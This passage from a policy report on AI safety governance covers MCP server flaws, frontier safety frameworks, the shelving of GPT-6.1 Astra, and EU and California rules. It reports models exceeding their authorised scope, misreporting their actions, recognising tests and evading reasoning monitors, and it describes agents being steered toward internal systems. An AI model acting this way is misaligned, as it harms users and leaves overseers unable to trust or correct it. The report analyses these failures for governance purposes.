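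Many of these servers may also have been short-lived experiments. Of the 464 servers Padilla confirmed in one round, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. Neither study compares attacks on servers that follow the latest rules with attacks on servers that do not, so the benefit of each revision remains unmeasured.

### One flaw at five organisations

In *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had all made the same error. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had reported the flaw to all five.

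Each server took a web address or similar input from an agent and sent a request based on it without checking the destination. An attacker who could influence the agent could give it the address of an internal system that the attacker could not reach from outside. The server might be able to reach that system and could pass back what it found.

Google's flaw, CVE-2026-14540, affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of MCP Toolbox for Databases and has a high severity score of 8.0. Google fixed it by adding lists of allowed and blocked network addresses and a defence against domain names that switch to a different address after a check. Stanciuc's report does not mention any attacker exploiting the flaw before the fix.

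Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural, and predicted that teams that shared no code or owner would all produce it. Five such cases support the prediction, but they do not show how common the flaw is, because Stanciuc does not say how many servers Mohiuddin checked. Web developers made this error long before MCP existed, but MCP encourages many more teams to build servers that accept addresses from a model, and an attacker may be able to manipulate that model.

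### Why the protocol spread faster than its safeguards

A calendar company that adopts MCP can immediately offer its service to every compatible assistant. The company's server becomes more useful as more assistants support MCP, and those assistants also benefit from each new server. Companies therefore adopted MCP without needing pressure from an auditor or regulator.

The first adopters of a safety standard rarely benefit in this way. Adding a login takes work and makes a server slightly harder to connect to, while its main benefit is preventing attacks. A company can impress customers by certifying its management system, but the certificate does not become more useful as competitors get their own.

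Unsafe defaults spread along with the useful features. MCP had no authorisation framework for almost five months after its launch, and a server built in that period does not benefit from a safer version of the protocol until its owner updates it. Padilla attributes MCP's rapid growth partly to how little work it takes to expose an existing database or other service through it, and developers can reduce that work further by leaving out the login.

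Ox Security made a broader version of this criticism in April 2026, claiming that a design decision in Anthropic's official MCP development kits could let attackers run commands on as many as 200,000 installations. According to Muncaster, Anthropic called this "expected behavior" and left individual projects to make their own fixes. Anthropic has a point, because starting a local MCP server means running a program on the user's computer. But thousands of developers copy the defaults in an official kit, so making one default safer could prevent more mistakes than fixing each project separately.

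The maintainers' general reply, in the specification's overview, is that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". This is right about consent, because a server cannot see Maya's screen and a dishonest host could falsely report that she had approved a call. The reply is less convincing about logins for remote servers. A client can tell whether a server asks for a token, so the specification could require clients to warn users about any server that does not, with an exception for public data.

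The maintainers have nevertheless shown that they can distribute improvements quickly. All four main development kits supported the July 2026 version on the day of its release. New servers built with those kits can use the stricter rules from the start, and the deprecated features will keep working for at least a year to give existing users time to switch.

### Guidance on agent security and identity

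Several outside bodies have published advice since MCP became popular. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) begins its list of threats with weak identity management and missing access control. OWASP has a top ten list of MCP risks, and Dhamsania reports that it ranks mismanaged tokens and exposed secrets first. On 30 April 2026, the NSA announced joint guidance with Australia's cyber security agency and others on adopting AI agents (NSA, 2026).

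The NSA's MCP guidance followed in May and is more specific. It recommends that organisations:

- sign messages cryptographically and give them expiry times, so that an attacker cannot alter them or reuse old ones;
- run each tool in a restricted environment, with access only to the files and networks it needs;
- log every call with its inputs and the identities involved;
- scan their own networks for MCP servers that nobody approved.

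These measures address several gaps in the specification, but they are recommendations, so a server can ignore them all and still conform to MCP. By contrast, a company that breaks the ETSI rule on limiting permissions fails to meet ETSI's baseline security standard.

The Agentic AI Foundation has set up working groups on identity and trust and on security and privacy. Its members include companies that build the most widely used assistants. If those companies refused to connect to servers that ignored a shared identity rule, toolmakers would have the same commercial reason to follow the rule as they had to adopt MCP.

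## Frontier safety frameworks: rules that developers write for themselves

Frontier safety frameworks deal with dangers that come from a model's own abilities. A login on a calendar server, for example, limits what an agent can reach but offers less protection against a model that can find new ways past logins. In its framework, a developer publishes how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and how it will respond to the results. The developer also interprets and amends its own framework, although California and the EU now have laws that refer to these frameworks.

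### From a threshold to a release decision

A typical framework has four steps. The developer defines a capability threshold, an ability that would make severe harm much more likely, such as helping a novice produce a known biological weapon. It then tests each new model for that ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must strengthen its safeguards, and someone in authority decides whether they are good enough for the company to release the model or continue developing it.

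OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, explains the difference. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, because it could do damage before any customer used it.

GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported on 18 August 2026 that preliminary evidence suggested the model might meet this threshold. After more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it did. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's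 *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* lists the company's added safeguards, including stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. OpenAI then released the model, so reaching a threshold triggers duties but does not in itself prevent release.

A model that receives poor prompts or no tools in tests will look less capable than it is, and an attacker may try harder than the testers did. Only seven of the 12 frameworks that METR compared address this problem. All 12 describe safeguards for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight give conditions for halting development. The frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research.

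Executives usually make the final decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, but the leadership can decide without it. A board committee can reverse the leadership's decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found only one other company, Naver of South Korea, whose framework gave its board a comparable role.

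### From the White House commitments to Seoul

Companies made looser promises before they wrote frameworks. In July 2023, seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. Nine more companies joined later. The commitments did not specify which test results should stop a release.

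METR introduced the idea of a framework with such conditions in the same year, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September. Anthropic (2026) describes the principle as an "if-then" commitment, under which the company introduces stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain capability level. Anthropic defined the early sets of safeguards in detail and left the later ones largely open, expecting to know more by the time it needed them. It hoped that rivals would copy the policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt similar frameworks. It also hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would persuade governments to act.

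At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more have joined since. The commitments carry no penalty for failing to publish. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025. Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had not, including Mistral of France and Zhipu AI of China. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in mid-2026.

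A company that needs nobody else's consent can revise its rules quickly. Anthropic issued eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, counting those in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the later ones it lists online. By comparison, SC 42 took more than four years to produce ISO/IEC 42001.

The same freedom lets a company weaken a rule. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research and gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The third version refers only to substantial acceleration from "historical rates", which is much harder to check. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several promises and dropped a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's changes. They point out that a revision might reflect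 something the company had learned, but outsiders cannot tell without a published explanation.

### What the Frontier Model Forum adds

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on how to set thresholds, assess capabilities and choose safeguards. The reports give developers shared terms and a record of methods others have tried, but they are guidance, and each member still sets its own thresholds.

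The Forum also runs an information exchange. In March 2025, it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one developer finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, for example, it can warn the others before attackers learn of it. Some frameworks now refer to the exchange. Amazon's includes sharing threat patterns and countermeasures through the Forum, and the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy provided for sharing findings about dangerous biological and chemical capabilities.

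Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report their own weaknesses, but it also keeps outsiders from knowing how much members share or whether a warning has stopped an attack. The Forum could turn its members' common practices into a minimum standard, as FAR.AI did for safeguards against jailbreaks, but so far it has mostly described and compared those practices.

### Low scores for the documents

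Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scored 0% on a criterion its framework did not mention and 100% on one it met to the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than statements that a company "may consider" something.

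The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, while Google DeepMind got 20% and Cohere came last with 8%. The team also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best existing framework on every criterion:

C = Σ wᵢ · maxⱼ(sᵢⱼ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢⱼ is company j's score on it. Suppose there are two criteria with equal weight. Company A scores 80% and 0%, an average of 40%, and Company B scores 10% and 60%, an average of 35%. A company that matched the higher score on each criterion would average 70%. The same calculation for the real frameworks gave 54%, three times the median.

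| Area | Median | Best score on each criterion combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, through safeguards and security | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Developers are furthest behind best practice in governance. Most have not adopted risk committees and internal audits, which they could borrow from banks or airlines. Even the best frameworks are weakest in risk analysis, where the methods may not exist yet, so copying a competitor would help less.

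The 54% may make the industry look slightly better than it is. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regarded as the leading developers. A company whose models are unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold can easily promise strict measures, because it may never have to carry them out.

Risk tolerance, the largest risk a company will accept, was among the weakest subjects. Every company scored below 25%, with Meta highest at 22%. Setting a tolerance requires both a severity and a probability. OpenAI defined harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not specify how likely such harm could be before it would hold back a model. A one-in-100 annual chance of 1,000 deaths amounts to ten expected deaths a year, while a one-in-a-million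 chance amounts to one every thousand years. A company could release a model under either assumption and claim to have followed the same definition.

Safeguards have the same problem. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable limits on misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

These scores rate documents, not conduct, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, which is a reason for some caution about that ranking.

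The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 2026. Anthropic got B- for its safety framework, OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C, Meta C- and xAI D. The four companies without a framework got D- or F. Reviewers criticised the lack of numerical thresholds and independent oversight, much as Stelling and colleagues had. But the two assessments are only partly independent, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence.

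A third assessment, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored all 16 signatories by comparing their promises with what they disclosed about their conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have good security but withhold the details so as not to help thieves, in which case the public cannot distinguish them from companies with poor security.

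OpenAI's scores of 83% on the White House commitments and 33% on its framework are compatible because they measure different things. The White House asked for broad efforts that a company could show it had made, while Stelling and colleagues looked for specific limits that would let an outsider predict the company's next decision.

### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the model was due in ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company had found high levels of deception in the model and a willingness to go beyond its assigned task without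 checking back.

Jain's explanation, as reported by Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, was that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported what it had done. For a customer, the combination is worse than either fault alone. For example, an agent might delete a folder that nobody asked it to touch and then leave the deletion out of its summary.

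This is good evidence that an internal test can stop a commercial launch, but weaker evidence that the published framework did so. The version of OpenAI's framework that METR compared in 2025 tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Deceiving a user during ordinary office work does not clearly belong to any of these categories. OpenAI has since updated the framework, but in any case the company set the "bar" itself, and different management could have set it lower.

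EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The report followed a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident showed that developers need more than an isolated computing environment to keep their most capable models contained. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the cancelled launch delayed its next Astra model by weeks.

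### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 removed the promise to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic gave three reasons:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Those tests could not establish that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.
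- **Slow government action.** Anthropic had hoped that crossed thresholds would lead to common rules, but policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". If a careful developer stops and a careless one continues, the world may end up with the same dangerous capability and the careful developer with less influence.

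Anthropic rejected the option of formally keeping the promise by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them, which it considered contrary to the spirit of the policy. Version 3.0 instead separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires a public roadmap of safety goals, which the company calls nonbinding, and reports every three to six months on the risks of its models. Outside experts must review those reports in certain circumstances.

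Critics reply that Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the promise. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think the company broke its commitments. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or withdrawn their pause pledges.

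Anthropic's reasons are serious, and it explained the change far more openly than Google DeepMind or xAI explained theirs. But a commitment to pause is meant to hold even when pausing would set the developer back. An outsider who used the 2023 policy to predict what Anthropic would do near a dangerous threshold would have been wrong.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in the new version of its policy. This threshold concerns AI speeding up the development of further AI, and an expected speed-up is enough to meet it. Anthropic based the declaration on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

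This declaration did not restore the duty to pause that Anthropic had removed in February. Anthropic's remaining duty is mainly to explain itself, through the risk reports and any outside review. In February, it had written that its models did not yet require such a review, which is harder to defend once the company expects them to accelerate its own research. Declaring early that the threshold had been met was the cautious choice, and it avoided a long argument over ambiguous tests. It also had much smaller consequences for Anthropic than it would have had if meeting the threshold could have stopped development.

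### What two companies' decisions suggest

The OpenAI decisions show that a developer will sometimes give up a launch date or interrupt its work for safety. OpenAI chose each measure itself and could decide when to resume. Anthropic withdrew a promise that might have stopped it indefinitely while its rivals continued. Two companies are a small sample, but given their incentives, we would expect them to accept delays they control and avoid open-ended ones.

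A clause that permits weaker safeguards when competitors have weaker ones makes the problem worse. If three developers each promise to be no riskier than the others and one lowers its safeguards, the other two can lower theirs and still keep their promises. Stelling and colleagues found versions of this comparison with competitors in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. The Frontier Model Forum has defended some flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage.

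A rule that applies to every developer would remove much of this difficulty. Anthropic and OpenAI support having the option to slow or pause development, but the Future of Life Institute notes that their support depends on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together in a way that can be verified. OpenAI has since proposed common thresholds at which developers would have to show that their safeguards work. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not yet specify the threshold or what would count as passing.

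### Why misaligned behaviour has no agreed threshold

Testers can show that a model has a dangerous capability by getting it to use that capability, for example to break into a well-protected test system. To test for misalignment, they have to predict what the model will choose to do, including in situations they have not thought of. Even many good choices during testing do not rule out a bad one in an unfamiliar situation.

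It is also unclear how much bad behaviour is too much. An agent that fails to mention a missing file and one that conceals a deleted database have both left something out of a report, but few customers would treat them alike. Permission also depends on what the user meant. If Maya asks her assistant to "sort out" a double booking, the assistant may reasonably move one appointment, but probably should not cancel her surgery.

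Stricter limits can also make an agent less useful. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. An agent that asked permission at every step would never exceed its instructions, just as a chatbot that refused everything would get an Excellent grade from AILuminate. A good standard would therefore have to measure both unauthorised behaviour and loss of usefulness.

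Existing frameworks have not settled these questions. Google DeepMind described its misalignment thresholds as exploratory and set no acceptable-risk criteria for them. OpenAI listed properties that a safe model should have, such as being unable to carry out dangerous tasks autonomously, but did not say how to measure them. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' measures against loss of control over a model. The median score was 6%, and the highest was 30%.

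A developer could avoid setting an absolute limit by requiring each model to behave at least as well as the one before it. OpenAI made this kind of comparison when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The rule is simple enough for an auditor to check, and it would prevent gradual decline, but it works only if a test result means the same thing for both models.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is in a test. Let r be the share of test tasks that the model recognises as tests. Let c be its rate of bad behaviour on those tasks, and b its rate on the rest. The rate that the testers measure is:

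m = r·c + (1 − r)·b

Suppose two models each overstep their instructions in 5% of the tasks they don't recognise as tests, and never in the tasks they do. The older model recognises 20% of the tests, so its measured rate is 4%. The newer model recognises 80%, so its measured rate is 1%. The newer model appears four times safer, although both would overstep in 5% of ordinary tasks.

Recognising a test does not distort the measurement if the model behaves the same way regardless, because b and c are then equal. But testers cannot easily find out whether b and c are equal. They also see only signs of recognition, such as a remark in the model's written reasoning, and a model might recognise a test without leaving any.

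In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, limits what its alignment tests show. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports more signs that the model recognised it was under evaluation. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. Either better behaviour or better recognition of simulated workplaces would produce that result. The lower rate is therefore weaker evidence of improvement than it would be if both models had recognised the same share of tests, though it does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves badly in real use.

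A model may pass a test that contains a trap because it respects the limits of its task or because it spotted the trap. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions one such test, in which OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra very hard hacking problems and hid a second answer in the software running the test. A model that takes the hidden answer has strayed outside its task. The post does not establish that Astra was pretending to respect those limits, but it is right that passing the test cannot rule this out.

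Failed tests remain much more informative than passed ones. When GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority and misreported its actions in tests, OpenAI learned that the model could do both. That gave the company reason to act even if the model had recognised some of the tests. Alignment tests would therefore give a standard stronger grounds for blocking a release than for approving one. The standard could also require testers to report how often a model showed signs of recognising the test, so that readers would know when two scores were not comparable.

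Other requirements could cover what happens after testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes isolation during research, monitoring during internal use and further protection after release. By November 2026, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools. An auditor could check this coverage from records without having to determine the model's intent.

Monitoring also has limits. Some monitors read the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-6.2 Astra system card reports that the newer model was better at evading this kind of monitor in some tests. A rule that requires monitoring would therefore also need to require a test of the monitor, and that test has the same weakness if the model detects it. Limits on permissions are more dependable because they hold whether or not the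 model detects monitoring.

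## EU harmonised standards and California's SB 53: how law uses private standards

A developer can rewrite its own safety framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. The EU and California have each passed a law that gives privately written documents more force. In the EU, authorities presume that a company meets a legal requirement if it follows an officially recognised standard that covers it. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

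### How a European standard gains legal effect

The EU's AI Act states many of its requirements in general terms. For example, it requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. High-risk systems are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software that sorts job applications. The Act follows the approach EU product law has used since 1985, in which legislation sets the essential requirements and harmonised standards supply the technical detail. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request.

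For AI, the Commission turned to CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations whose members are national standards bodies. They set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described the procedure:

1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request that lists the legal requirements to cover. It sent the first AI request in 2023 and an amended one in 2025.
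2. Experts appointed by the national bodies write a draft. Commission officials attend meetings and advise on the law, but they do not draft or vote.
3. The draft goes to enquiry, when anyone can comment through a national body. A formal vote normally follows.
4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, which at this point has no special legal effect.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the Act. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.
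6. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

Citation creates the "presumption of conformity". Suppose a firm that sells a tool for sorting job applications follows the cited standard on quality management. Authorities must assume that the firm meets the Act's quality-management requirement unless they have evidence that it does not. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so it would not help the firm if the tool kept no logs. Harmonised standards count as voluntary because the firm may prove compliance in another way, but doing so takes more work and the authorities may not agree.

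A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 does not bring this benefit. The Commission assessed that standard and found "foundational differences" from the AI Act in its concept of risk and its overall objective. According to DIN, the scope of the European draft on risk management excludes risks faced by organisations, because the Act is concerned with harm to other people.

### One standard in force and the rest behind schedule

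Only the quality-management standard, EN 18286, has completed the procedure, according to records from the technology regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert and the Luxembourg government site Portail Qualité.

| Subject | AI Act article | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | 17 | Adopted on 12 July 2026. Presumption of conformity from 14 October |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | 9 | Draft. Germany's comment period closed on 11 November |
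| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | 15 | Draft, sent to enquiry on 7 May. Publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | 12 | Draft, sent to enquiry on 28 May. Publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
| Data governance, conformity assessment | 10, 43 | Technical reports published in 2024, but no harmonised standard |
| Transparency, human oversight, accuracy | 13, 14, 15 | No harmonised standard |

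CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the first standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life, which makes it a management standard like ISO/IEC 42001. The risk-management draft deals more directly with the product, but according to DIN it "does not specify acceptable risk levels" and instead requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk. The firm with the job-application tool would still decide how many good candidates the tool may wrongly reject.

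The cybersecurity draft was due to go to enquiry in August 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, but went out more than eight months late. The logging draft was more than 15 months late, based on the dates in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports that the two bodies asked JTC 21 to let small groups of already active experts finish the key drafts. They had also frozen new projects that the Commission had not requested. A standard that passes its enquiry vote can now skip the formal vote. If it does, the committee deals with the enquiry comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This saves months, but if a trade union spots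 a serious gap during the enquiry, the standard may gain legal effect before the committee fixes it.

### How late standards postponed the law

Most duties for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. Duties for uses such as hiring and law enforcement now start on 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

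The amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives late standards as a reason. Its second recital states that delays to standards and to national supervision had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission's November 2025 proposal, covered in ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), would have tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards. The final law has fixed dates instead, so another missed deadline at JTC 21 will not move them automatically.

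Companies could legally have complied without standards, but lawmakers were unwilling to enforce the duties before the standards existed, so a private committee's delays postponed legal protection for job applicants by 16 months. The record contains no sign that anyone on the committee stalled on purpose, but a company that dislikes the Act benefits when the standards are late.

The new dates may still be too early. The Commission took about three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. If CEN and CENELEC publish the logging standard on time and the Commission cites it at the same pace, it would gain legal effect around the start of September 2027, leaving companies three months to adapt. If the cybersecurity and logging standards slip again by as much as they did before enquiry, both will miss the December 2027 date. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the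 changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gained time. This is fair with regard to the standards, because the amendment gave the committee longer but didn't make its task easier.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The JTC 21 standards mainly concern high-risk systems, and an LLM is not high-risk merely because it is powerful. The AI Act treats models such as GPT and Gemini as general-purpose AI models and gives their developers separate duties. If a firm builds its job-application tool on an OpenAI model, the firm has the high-risk duties for the tool and OpenAI has the general-purpose duties for the model. No harmonised standard covers the general-purpose duties yet. Until one does, developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply.

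Independent experts wrote the Code with comments from companies, academics and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI (Kroet, 2025). Anthropic also signed, but Meta declined (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

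The Code has two chapters for all signatories. One asks them to document their models, including where the training data came from, and the other to have a policy for respecting copyright. The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Their developers must:

- write a safety and security framework and keep it up to date;
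- assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people;
- decide, against criteria set in advance, whether the remaining risk is acceptable;
- protect the model's weights from theft;
- report to the Commission's AI Office on each model and on serious incidents.

This covers many more LLM risks than EN 18286 does, including dangerous capabilities and misaligned behaviour. But developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so the Code has no common pass mark either.

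The Code is more specific about who inside the company is responsible. Commitment 8 requires developers to assign four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Developers must also give the people in these roles enough money, staff, information and computing power. Stelling and colleagues found developers furthest behind best practice in governance, so firm rules are useful here, but the wording is not yet clear enough. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published 15 months after the Code, spends most of its analysis on what the allocation of roles means and adds a detailed checklist.

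A company cannot be fined for breaking the Code itself. The legal duties are in the AI Act, and they apply equally to Meta, which must show compliance by other means. The Commission began enforcing the duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

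Signing the Code has practical advantages. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi reported that they could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The AI Office also chairs a task force of signatories, which first met in January 2026 and discusses how to apply the Code. However, following the Code does not give a developer a presumption of conformity, as following a harmonised standard can.

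### SB 53 and the duty to keep a promise

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires each large developer to write and publish its own framework for catastrophic risk. The legislature did not ask anyone to write a standard. The law counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million and it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold.

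The framework must describe how the company incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law names no standard and doesn't require a company to follow any. A developer could cite ISO/IEC 42001 for its management and the Frontier Model Forum's reports for its testing. This open wording lets a company add a better standard to its framework without a new law or a citation in an official gazette. But no public body first checks whether the standard is good enough, whereas the Commission did check ISO/IEC 42001 and rejected it.

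A company must comply with the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. When xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in 2025, it risked only criticism, but the same lapse today could bring a penalty. That penalty is small for companies of this size. By comparison, the EU's maximum fine for a developer with revenue of $10 billion would be $300 million.

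A company can still change its promises, but if it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement addresses the complaint that Google DeepMind and xAI had weakened their rules without a clear explanation. It would not have prevented Anthropic from removing its promise to pause, because Anthropic explained the change. SB 53 also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate" testing than a promise of 1,000 hours of testing.

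*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the most detailed account of SB 53 so far. It describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies gain powers to verify the companies' claims. The argument for this approach is that lawmakers know too little to write detailed rules now, but waiting could leave the public exposed. Disclosure should produce the evidence for better rules later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

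California relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. Singer and colleagues conclude that the state needs to strengthen its system of people and organisations able to evaluate models. California also has a law about independent verification organisations. Singer and colleagues want the government to receive enough information about serious incidents, and they note that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They also call for a response to AI that fully automates AI research. SB 53 addresses part of that problem by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

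More than a year after SB 53 passed, officials still have to settle some basic questions, including how detailed a framework must be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. Singer and colleagues wrote their report to guide those decisions, and the benefits they expect from the law depend on officials deciding well. Nobody has yet shown that the law has reduced accidents. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The second move brings some technical knowledge into the state government.

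### Private committees and fundamental rights

Critics object that the European system lets private bodies settle political questions. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, explains that, in theory, EU institutions make the political decisions and standards bodies make purely technical ones. That division works reasonably well for setting the strength of a lift cable. For a hiring tool, however, someone has to decide how much more often it may reject women than men, and engineers have no special authority to make that decision.

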